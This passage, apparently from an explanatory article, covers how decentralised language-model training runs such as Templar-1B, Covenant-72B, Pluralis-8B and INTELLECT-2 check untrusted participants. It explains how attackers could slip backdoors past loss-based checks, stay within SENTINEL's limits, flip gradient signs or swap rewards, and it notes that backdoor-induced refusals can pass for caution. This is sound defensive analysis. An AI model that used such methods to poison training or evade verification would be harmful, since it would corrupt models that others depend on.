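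Ratings were necessary because Templar-1B's validators could test only five participants per round. Bittensor allows up to 192 participants per project, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. If all 192 places were filled, a validator would test each participant about once every 38 rounds, or roughly every 54 minutes, since Templar-1B's rounds lasted 84 seconds.

### Catching copies and duplicates

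A copy of a useful update lowers the loss as much as the original. To detect copies, the validator also calculates the loss score on the portion of text assigned to that participant, where an honest update should do better than on random text. It keeps a running average of the results:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

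The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. Suppose γ is 0.9. If an honest participant gets +1 in 90% of tests, its μ settles around 0.8. A copier gets +1 and −1 about equally often, so its μ stays near zero, usually within 0.23 of it. The same happens to a party that sends one update under ten names, because the update matches at most one of the ten assigned portions.

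The formula ignores the size of the difference. A participant could therefore copy most of an update, add a few steps of training on its own portion of the data, and perhaps pass with much less work than an honest participant. It would have to do this quickly, because validators accept updates only during a short period at the end of each round. Lidin and colleagues don't report how many copiers Gauntlet caught.

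### Checks that take little computation

The validator checks a larger group of participants in simpler ways, and always includes those whose updates currently enter the average. It checks that each update arrived on time and has the right format. It also checks that the participant is training the current model. For this, each participant sends two parameters from every block of weights, and the validator computes

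$$\text{SyncScore}_p = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{p}\right|$$

where N is the number of parameters sent and α is the learning rate. In Templar-1B, participants averaged the updates and then kept only the sign of each value, so every parameter moved up or down by exactly α per round. A participant that missed one round therefore scores 1. Anyone who scores above 3 fails.

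The score measures longer delays only roughly, because upward and downward parameter changes cancel. A participant four rounds behind would fail if the parameters had kept moving in the same direction, but if they had moved at random, it would have to be about 15 rounds behind to fail.

Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it from 0.8 to 0.19. This helps against a trick described by Learn Bittensor, in which participants worked until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards.

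### From scores to pay and influence

A participant's final score combines the two results:

$$\text{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p$$

To set its share of the pay, the validator subtracts the lowest score in the run and squares the result:

$$x_p = \frac{(\text{PeerScore}_p - \min)^2}{\sum_k (\text{PeerScore}_k - \min)^2}$$

The G participants with the highest scores each have a weight of 1/G in the average, and the others have no influence. G was 15 in Templar-1B and at most 20 in Covenant-72B.

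Suppose three participants each have a rating of 30. The first is honest, the second has been copying for a long time, and the third has been honest so far but now multiplies its update by 1,000. The validator tests all three. The test results in this example are invented but plausible.

| | Honest | Copier | Oversized update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss score, random text | 0.010 | 0.010 | −4.0 |
| Loss score, assigned text | 0.014 | 0.009 | −4.1 |
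| μ before and after | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.05 → −0.06 | 0.80 → 0.62 |
| Rating after the test | 31 | 31 | 27 |
| Final score | 25.4 | −1.7 | 16.7 |
| Share of pay among the three | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The copier earns nothing, although its update was as useful as the honest one. The oversized update is a much worse problem, because its sender's score falls by only 30%. If enough other participants score below 16.7, the update still enters the average and its sender earns payment.

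Often the validator won't test a given update at all. If it tests updates from five of 24 participants at random, it skips any given update 79% of the time. Scores build up over many rounds, so they work well against participants who consistently submit bad updates but poorly against someone who submits only one.

In Templar-1B, the loss test couldn't detect an oversized update because the validator applied only the sign of each value. A useful update multiplied by 1,000 therefore scored the same as the original. The table assumes instead that the validator applies the update at full size.

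Protecting against large updates therefore requires limiting their size, much as norm clipping does. Learn Bittensor reports that on Christmas Day someone disrupted the whole network by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing it and strengthened the defences afterwards. Templar-1B relied on the equal scaling described earlier. In Covenant-72B, Gauntlet scaled updates relative to their median length, which an attacker can't shift far without controlling about half of the updates.

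### When squaring rewards one strong identity

Lidin and colleagues squared the scores to encourage each participant to pool its hardware under one identity. Suppose a participant owns ten GPUs, the lowest score in the run is zero, and ten GPUs together score ten times as high as one. If the participant uses a single identity with a score of 10, its squared score is 100. If it uses ten identities with a score of 1 each, their squared scores add up to only 10, so it would earn roughly a tenth as much.

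Squaring the score favours a single identity only if the score grows faster than the square root of computing power. If one GPU scores 1 and ten GPUs together score 3.2, the squared score is about 10 for one identity with all ten GPUs. Ten identities with one GPU each also total 10, so splitting makes no difference. If the ten GPUs together score only 2, the single identity gets 4 while the ten identities still total 10, so splitting earns more.

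The score may not always grow that fast. Training on more text makes an update less noisy, but each addition helps less than the one before. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a participant that processed twice as much text got a clearly higher rating, but this result doesn't show how the score grows over a wider range.

Subtracting the lowest score from each score before squaring it makes splitting GPUs across several identities less attractive. Suppose ten GPUs score 10 as one identity, or 4 each as ten identities. With a lowest score of zero, ten identities would earn more, since 10 × 4² = 160 and 10² = 100. With a lowest score of 3, they would earn less, since their total falls to 10 × 1² = 10 while the single identity has 7² = 49.

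None of this limits a saboteur, because squaring affects pay but not influence over the model. Everyone in the top G has the same weight in the average, so an attacker with enough hardware to keep three identities in Templar-1B's top 15 would control 20% of it, while a single identity would control 6.7% no matter how good its update was.

Steep rewards can also encourage participants to hoard their models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that this happened in an earlier Bittensor project, which paid only the best participant and whose replacement the paper introduces. Gauntlet reduces that problem by paying only for updates that participants publish. However, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, an article on a community news site, the project behind Gauntlet moved to a winner-takes-all contest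 after Covenant-72B was finished, and pays nobody if it detects gaming.

### What the two runs achieved

Participants trained Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for 20,000 rounds on educational web text. The organisers gave them a program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but participants were allowed to process more. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a similar model conventionally with 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round.

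Templar-1B did about as well as the conventional model on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. It scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2%, and the conventional model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%. Templar-1B learned faster in the first half of training, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that rewards led participants to process more text or improve their methods.

The comparison is per round, not per token. Lidin and colleagues estimate that Templar-1B used 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the open run may have needed more text for the same result. It may also have wasted a lot of computation. About 200 GPUs took part, according to Learn Bittensor, but each round's average included only 15 updates.

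Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI presented in March 2026, was a much larger trial. Participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in rounds of about 21 minutes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven multiple-choice tests. K2 and LLaMA-2 were trained in ordinary datacentres.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
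| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
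| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly better than the two earlier runs over the internet and roughly level with the datacentre models. Its lead on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, owes much to the last 1.3% of the training text, which included instructions, code and mathematics. Before that final phase it scored 62.5%, below both datacentre models. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models used different data and training recipes. This level of performance is also low by current standards. Clark wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

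Even so, the result is good evidence that a run open to strangers can produce a working model of this size. If the average had included many updates that were faulty or made without doing all the work, the scores would probably have been lower.

### Twenty participants or seventy?

Reports of Covenant-72B give different numbers of participants because they count different things. Each round could average updates from at most 20 participants. A mean of 24.4 participants sent updates per round, and 16.9 had theirs included. At least 70 different identities contributed over the whole run.

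Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower limit on the number of distinct participants because an identity on Bittensor can change owners. But one party can also hold several identities, so the true number could be below 70.

Gauntlet left about 31% of updates out of the average, even though three of the 20 places stayed empty on average. The validator therefore probably rejected some updates when it had room for them. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how common each was, so the figures can't show how many participants tried to cheat.

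### Is an update good if it lowers the loss?

The argument for Gauntlet is that an update that lowers the loss must be helpful, however the participant produced it, because the loss measures what training is supposed to improve. Checking the loss works well against random numbers, outdated weights and crude sabotage, but not against backdoors.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that standard evaluations can fail to detect backdoors. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, and the validator tests an update on 100,000 random tokens. The sample has about a 1% chance of containing the phrase. Even if it does, a backdoor that raises the loss on one token by 10 raises the sample's average loss by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the honest participant's gain in the example above.

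A saboteur in Covenant-72B could also have added a few thousand poisoned tokens to the 11.8 million assigned ones and still passed the comparison with assigned text. Compression limited participants to sending 64 of every 4,096 values in an update, but they chose which ones, so a saboteur could have picked those that mattered most for the backdoor.

Templar-1B's use of signs stops an attacker from moving any parameter by more than α in a round. But if the honest updates to a parameter nearly cancel out, a tiny contribution from an attacker can determine the direction of a full step. Suppose the honest updates contribute +0.001 to an average and an attacker contributes −0.002. Plain averaging would move the parameter in proportion to the total of −0.001, while Templar-1B would move it by the full α.

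Loss scores are also an imperfect measure of honest work. The validator scores each update separately, so two nearly identical updates both score well, although the second adds little to the first. An update that teaches the model something rare scores poorly because it barely lowers the loss on random text, much as the median ignored the hospital with rare patients. Participants also earn more by lowering the loss immediately, which isn't always best for the finished model.

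Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss malicious behaviour. Their controlled simulations included no attackers, only a participant with extra data and one that had fallen behind. They say that equal scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice, but give no figures. Learn Bittensor claims that training tolerates only 5 to 7.5% bad contributions, but doesn't explain where that range comes from.

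The report on Covenant-72B includes no test for backdoors, and no independent audit appears to have been published. Covenant AI released the final weights and intermediate versions, so anyone can attempt an audit, but it would be hard without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that most methods for screening updates were designed for classifiers. One reconstructs triggers by adjusting the pixels of an image, which has no equivalent in text. Refusals caused by a backdoor can also look like ordinary caution. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores show that the run produced a capable model, but they provide almost no evidence about backdoors.

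### Who checks the validators?

Participants can trust their scores only if they trust the validators. Several validators can score the same participants, and Bittensor combines their scores with a method called Yuma consensus. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how it limits exaggerated scores. If validator i has a share $S_i$ of the stake and gives participant j the score $W_{ij}$, the highest score that counts is the largest w for which

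$$\sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge 0.5$$

Suppose one validator gives an accomplice a score of 0.9 and two others give it 0.1. If the first validator has 40% of the stake, too little stake supports 0.9, so its score also counts as 0.1. If it has 60%, its 0.9 counts in full and the combined score is 0.58. The method protects against dishonest validators only if they hold a minority of the stake.

For Gauntlet, even this protection covers only pay. Only the validator with the largest stake chose whose updates entered the average, and it also told newcomers where to download the current model. It could therefore exclude honest participants, admit accomplices or give newcomers altered weights. It didn't need a majority, so a validator with 30% of the stake would decide if the others held 25, 25 and 20%. Participants had little choice but to use the updates it chose, because otherwise their models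 would drift from the validator's and fail the synchronisation check.

Other people could notice such abuse, since participants' updates are public and anyone with enough hardware can recalculate the scores. But Lidin and colleagues describe no procedure for overruling the leading validator. They say future versions could share these tasks among several validators.

Stake on Bittensor is also highly concentrated. Lui and Sun analysed almost two years of records from 64 projects and found that the richest 1% of wallets typically held 90% of a project's stake. In more than half of the projects, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Rewards were also more strongly correlated with stake than with performance. For people doing the AI work, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.8 for stake and 0.1 to 0.3 for performance.

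Ownership looks more concentrated in these figures because most wallets belong to participants who don't validate and may need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% typically held 66% of the stake. The correlation between stake and reward may also partly run the other way, because people who earn more tokens have more to stake. "Performance" means agreement among validators, which isn't an independent measure of quality. The records end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed its reward system and a year before Covenant AI presented its model, so they don't describe the validators in Covenant AI's training run.

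Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But it would bring back the Sybil problem that stake is supposed to solve, because a rich holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens across many wallets.

The blockchain also has a central authority. CVJ.CH reports that the Opentensor Foundation, an organisation behind Bittensor, controls the process that confirms transactions. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), its founder said it left because Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network and had suspended payments to its projects. Steeves denied being able to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions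 after Covenant AI exit*.

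## Participants who hold only part of the model

Gauntlet's validator holds the whole model, so it can test an update by applying it and measuring the loss. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only one stage and sends activations and gradients, which a validator can't test this way.

### How an error spreads

Suppose a model has three stages on three machines. Each stage multiplies the number it receives by its weight, and the weights are 2, 3 and 1. An input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, and the last stage outputs 6. The correct output is 5, and the loss is ½(output − 5)². In the backward pass, each stage multiplies the gradient it receives by its input to get the gradient for its weight. It also multiplies the gradient it receives by its weight to get the gradient it passes to the previous stage. The table shows what happens if the second machine flips the sign of one message.

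| | All honest | False activation | False gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sent to stage 3 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Final output | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Gradient for stage 3's weight | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Gradient for stage 1's weight | 3 | −33 | −3 |

The false activation makes both honest machines' gradients 11 times as large and gives stage 1's gradient the wrong sign. The false gradient harms only the earlier stage. Both honest machines computed correctly from the inputs they received, so an auditor who repeats their work from the same inputs will find nothing wrong.

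Robust aggregation doesn't solve this problem, because it compares several estimates of the same quantity. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a run with a single pipeline has no parallel values to compare. Extra pipelines help less than they might seem to, because each copy of a stage processes different text, so honest activations differ. A robust rule can still combine the weights that copies of a stage exchange, but honest machines may have computed those weights from false activations.

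### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models split across six machines, with a simulated attacker controlling one of the middle stages. The attacker either flipped the signs of the stage's activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. The table shows the models' perplexity (lower is better) when the attacker did this 30% or 70% of the time.

| Model and text | No attack | Activations, 30% | Activations, 70% | Gradients, 30% | Gradients, 70% |
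|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web text | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), paper abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), web text | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Frequent tampering ruined the models. But at the 30% tampering rate, the attacked model did better than the untouched one in 7 of 12 tests (including those on a third set of texts). Lu and colleagues suspect that the untouched models had overfitted, which would make them a poor baseline.

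One proposed defence gives each machine a copy of the previous stage's layers. Machine 4, for example, receives the outputs of machines 2 and 3 through a trusted server. It runs the copied layers on machine 2's output and raises an alarm if the result differs from machine 3's. The server can't tell whether machine 3 sent a false output or machine 4 raised a false alarm, so it skips both stages for that batch and sends machine 2's output straight to machine 5. A malicious machine can use this to make the server skip an honest neighbour.

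Lu and colleagues say their method detects tampering with 100% probability, but they base this on a logical argument and didn't measure it. They assume a single attacker. If machines 3 and 4 collude, machine 4 can fail to report a false output from machine 3 and process it correctly, and machine 5's check will pass. The check also requires an exact match, which different types of GPU often don't produce.

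Their experiments tested only the recovery step. On web text, skipping the suspected stages gave OPT-350M a perplexity of 34.9, compared with 3,564 without a defence. All eight defended models also beat the unattacked models. This again suggests a weak baseline, so the tests don't show how much skipping stages reduces quality.

### Comparing messages with a running average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, proposed a check that doesn't repeat any work. Between every two stages, a trusted verifier keeps a running average of the activations that pass through it:

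$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r}$$

Here $h_{t,r}$ is the activation from copy r of the stage at step t, and d is the number of copies. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients.

The verifier then measures how far each new message is from the average in four ways, including the typical difference between values and the share of values with the opposite sign. It sets limits on these distances using recent honest messages. If the median distance is 10 and the middle half lies between 9 and 11, the usual rule flags any distance at least 1.5 × 2 = 3 from the median, which means 7 or less, or 13 or more. The verifier adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare.

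A participant is banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. A false activation also makes honest later stages look abnormal, so the verifier that detects it signals later verifiers to ignore that batch. The verifiers also send back the stored average gradient, so training continues without alerting the attacker.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each. They ran 1,000 steps with honest machines only, then made a quarter of the machines in the attacked stages malicious. The table shows the loss after 5,000 steps.

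| Tampering | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations with all signs flipped | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients with noise that imitates normal variation | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
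| Gradients with all signs flipped | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The method works well against crude attacks, usually detecting them within about seven steps. The verifier needs the history of past averages. When it compared old activations with only the current average, 77% of the machines it banned were honest, and the loss rose to 6.2.

Flipped gradients escaped detection completely, probably because honest gradients vary around an average close to zero, so a flipped gradient is about as far from that average as the original. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 makes perplexity almost a fifth higher. In the DiLoCo tests described earlier, exchanging updates 20 times less often raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

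Results were less consistent for larger models. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the verifiers missed every attacker who added noise to activations. They caught every attacker who sent old activations, but 62.5% of the machines they banned in that test were honest. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 machines, they caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was about 0.05 higher than without an attack.

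Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and keeps a copy of the running average to imitate it. The verifiers caught all of these attackers, but the attack was far from subtle, since it raised the loss to 7.8 when there were no checks. The verifiers test whether a message looks normal, not whether it is correct, so an attacker can make smaller changes that stay within the limits. According to the paper's convergence theorem, such changes can shift the final model by an amount proportional to the limit.

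The method also depends on honest machines at both ends of the pipeline, trusted verifiers, and an honest majority in every stage. It isn't designed to stop backdoors, but it avoids duplication, which Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate would halve the training speed.

### What Pluralis kept under its own control

Pluralis-8B shows how an operator can rule out some of these attacks by keeping certain positions for itself. The 40-day run, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (Pluralis's website gives 531.8 billion). Avraham and colleagues credit 176 contributors, who supplied 330 machines. The 669 joins and 607 departures they report include machines that left and came back. At most about 60 contributed machines took part at once.

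The model had seven stages. Programs called trainers, which don't need a GPU, carried each batch from one stage to the next, so contributors never sent activations directly to each other.

| Position | Who held it | What this prevents contributors from doing |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Pluralis, 8 machines | Replacing the input text at the start of the pipeline |
| Last stage | Pluralis, 16 machines | Reporting a false loss or training the model towards the wrong next words |
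| Trainers | Apparently Pluralis | Choosing the text, or altering messages on their way between stages |
| Averaging of weights | Pluralis | Announcing a false average |
| Admission and monitoring | Pluralis | Connecting without permission or forging progress reports |
| Five middle stages | Pluralis, 4 machines each, and contributors | – |

The paper doesn't say outright who ran the trainers, but it describes Pluralis adding them, stopping them and assigning them new text. Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages alone supplied about 30% of the run's computing capacity.

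Contributors in the middle stages could still send false activations, gradients or weights. A typical middle stage had 16 machines, and contributors supplied 12 of them. If an attacker had one machine in each of the five middle stages, and trainers shared the batches equally among the machines in each stage, about 28% of batches would pass through at least one of the attacker's machines. If each participant held the whole model instead, five machines out of 80 would produce only 6% of the updates. Pluralis currently allows five machines per account, so the attacker would need only one account if its machines landed in different stages.

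The trainers are well placed to check for tampering because they see every message between stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Agora, propose using them as verifiers. Avraham and colleagues don't describe any such check in Pluralis-8B. It would have worked only if fewer than eight of the 16 machines in each stage were malicious.

#### Tests of missing machines

To test how the system handles machines dropping out, Avraham and colleagues shut down between one and five simulated contributors during an averaging round. The rest still exchanged more than 90% of the required data. Shutting down four of the machines that compute the averages disrupted only the current round.

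A separate test with a model of about 1 billion parameters made machines miss averaging rounds repeatedly. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of machines completed a round, and sped up again after the faulty ones had gone. Similarly, when many contributors left the live run at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

In all these cases, the faulty machines were absent or late. The paper reports no test in which a machine sent false activations, gradients or weights. One of the safeguards, which shuts a machine down if it fails two out of three averaging rounds, runs in the contributor's own software, so an attacker could delete it.

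The paper doesn't report any hostile participant either. The Authorizer, Pluralis's admission server, refused 3.3 million join requests, most of them when the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% failed for a group of other reasons, including an outdated or modified program. A modified program is the nearest thing to a sign of hostility in the paper, but people also modify programs for harmless reasons.

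Severe sabotage is unlikely because the loss stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run, but that run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. A backdoor or a small drop in quality could have gone unnoticed.

### Models that nobody can take away

Pluralis also splits models for a commercial reason. If every participant can keep a copy of the finished model, nobody has to pay to use it, and contributors have no income to share. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of contributors, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and could have assembled the whole model.

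Where every stage is open, an outsider could also collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until it has held each stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes making pieces collected at different times incompatible with each other.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 2 and the next begins by multiplying by 3, so together they multiply by 6. The two machines agree on a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6. The product is still 6. Later they do the same with 0.5, and the weights become 5 and 1.2. An attacker who copied the 10 earlier and the 1.2 later gets a product of 12, which is wrong. In a real model, the random number is a large matrix T that has an inverse:

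$$V \leftarrow V\,T, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U is the first of the next. Both machines then discard T.

After 10,000 of these changes, the perplexity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model had each moved by less than 0.01. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed a finished model's responses by 3% and added 1.6% overhead in training. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched pieces by training it further, which took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train one from scratch. Avraham and colleagues describe the method as an extension of their approach and don't report using it in Pluralis-8B.

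#### Does this help to detect tampering?

The method is meant to protect the weights, so its effect on detection has to be inferred from the design. It would make some attacks harder. In model replacement, the attacker first trains a complete model with a backdoor, but a participant with one stage can't train the whole model or run it to check whether a backdoor works. A free-rider who resends old activations would be easier to catch, because the old activations would no longer fit the next stage's weights.

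But changing T would interfere with SENTINEL, because each change also alters the activations between the stages, and the verifier's running average no longer applies. A step in Pluralis-8B took about 50 seconds. With a new T every 30 seconds, an average over ten steps would mix activations that aren't comparable.

The machines could give each T to the verifier, which could then convert its average. A rotation, one kind of matrix that Long and colleagues use, preserves the overall distance between two activations but not the number of values with opposite signs, so the verifier would have to recalculate some of its limits. The verifier would also become a target, because anyone who stole its record of past matrices could fit old pieces of the model together.

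The changes also create a new opportunity for sabotage. In Long and colleagues' procedure, one stage generates a matrix T and its inverse and sends them to the next. A malicious participant running the first stage could apply one matrix to its own weights and send the next stage a matrix that isn't its inverse, making the two stages incompatible.

Hiding the weights also makes independent audits much harder. Anyone can inspect Covenant-72B's public weights, but outsiders could test an unextractable model only by sending it inputs and reading its answers. They would have to rely on the operator for anything more.

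## Reinforcement learning on text written by untrusted participants

In reinforcement learning, untrusted participants can generate rollouts while a trusted party does all the training, but the participants may send text that the model shouldn't learn from.

INTELLECT-2, the run that Prime Intellect completed in May 2025, worked this way. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted training machines. The outside machines had little to upload, since an answer of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Each new version of the model was a 62-gigabyte download, but workers didn't need it immediately. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, training went just as well when the rollouts came from weights four steps old. Generating text also takes less memory than training, so a machine with four consumer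 graphics cards (RTX 3090s) was enough to take part.

Some swarms have no trusted trainer. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model, shares its rollouts with everyone, and trains on the whole collection. Malicious text reaches every copy directly unless each participant filters what it receives.

### One score for a whole answer

Both kinds of system often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage:

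$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

INTELLECT-2 used groups of 16 answers. If four answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups and requested more rollouts.

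### The path of a rollout in INTELLECT-2

1. The training machines send new weights to relay servers, and workers download them. This took 14 minutes on average. Each worker compares a checksum of its copy with the official one, because it could lose its stake for using the wrong weights.
2. The worker asks a central server which training step still needs rollouts. A formula assigns the problems.
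3. The worker generates answers, calculates their rewards, and records fingerprints of the model's internal activations.
4. It uploads the file, and a blockchain entry alerts the validators.
5. If the validators accept the file, the training machines can use it. If they reject it, the worker loses stake and has to leave the run.

The formula in step 2 computes a seed by multiplying the worker's address by the step number and adding the number of files the worker has already submitted in that step. The seed determines which problems the worker gets. Validators repeat the calculation, so a worker can't pick easy problems or reuse old answers. All the inputs are predictable, though, so an attacker could in principle generate many addresses before registering and keep one that will receive convenient problems.

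Validators also check that workers did not cut answers short to save money, since longer answers cost more to generate. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end marker, and in the second case the model must have given that marker a probability above 0.1.

Rewards had weaker protection. Workers calculated them, which for programming problems included running the tests, and the only check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that reported values lie within set limits. A worker could therefore generate 16 answers honestly but swap the rewards for correct and wrong ones. In the example above, the 12 wrong answers would then have an advantage of 0.58 and the four correct ones −1.73, so training would make the wrong answers more likely. The trusted machines could prevent this by recalculating the rewards. That is easy for mathematics, where a program compares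 the result with a stored solution, but for programming problems they would have to run code submitted by untrusted workers.

Two other features limited the damage from bad rollouts, although Jaghouar and colleagues introduced them to keep training stable. INTELLECT-2 limited the size of each combined update, and it set a cap of 4 on the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when training on the batch began. Standard GRPO limits this ratio only for good answers, so a token in a bad answer whose probability had risen 100-fold could dominate an update.

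The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B, the model it started from, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (78.8 against 76.6) and a programming benchmark (67.8 against 66.1), but lower on a test of following instructions (81.5 against 83.4). The run shows that the division of labour works at this scale. It is weak evidence about sabotage, because QwQ-32B was already strong and could have kept most of its score even if many rollouts had been useless. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files the validators rejected.

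### How TOPLOC checks the model

The fingerprints in step 3 come from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method for showing which model processed a text. As a model generates text, its last layer produces thousands of activations for each token. For every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 activations furthest from zero and records their positions and values. Rounding differences between GPUs rarely change which activations are furthest from zero, but using a different model usually does.

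To save space, the worker sends a curve that passes through the recorded points. Suppose the layer produced only six numbers and the worker kept two: −8 in position 2 and 6 in position 4. The line y = 7x − 22 passes through both points, so the worker sends 7 and −22. The verifier runs the model itself and finds that its largest values are −7.9 in position 2 and 6.1 in position 4. The line gives −8 and 6 there, which is close enough. A different model might have its largest value, 7, in position 1, where the line gives −15, so the verifier would reject the file.

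With 128 points, the curve is a polynomial with 128 coefficients. It takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for all the activations of a model with 8 billion parameters. In INTELLECT-2, recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

Checking is faster than generating because the verifier already has the finished text. A generating model must produce each token before it can start on the next, and it uses all its weights each time. The verifier can compute the activations for every position in a single parallel pass.

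Jaghouar and colleagues say checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation, but the typical saving is smaller. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that checking used 25 times less compute on average in a later project. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the usual gain in throughput at only three to five times. Efficient servers narrow the gap by generating many answers at once, which lowers the average compute time per answer.

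Validators saved more work by checking only a random selection of files. In INTELLECT-2's shorter experiment, these checks usually finished within a minute. Workers didn't know which files would be checked, and those who failed a check lost stake and their place in the run. As with random audits of training, the stake has to be large enough to outweigh what a worker saves by cheating.

### Error rates and disputed limits

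Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes in tests with different models, altered prompts and different numerical precision. One altered prompt told the model to always praise tacos. The researchers acknowledge that subtler changes could be harder to detect.

The SYNTHETIC-2 project put a newer version of TOPLOC into real use. Over three days, 1,253 GPUs generated four million samples. Some models were too large for one machine, so several machines each ran one stage of the model. If the last stage's output passed, the validator accepted the whole group's work. Otherwise, it replayed the stages one by one to find the first faulty machine.

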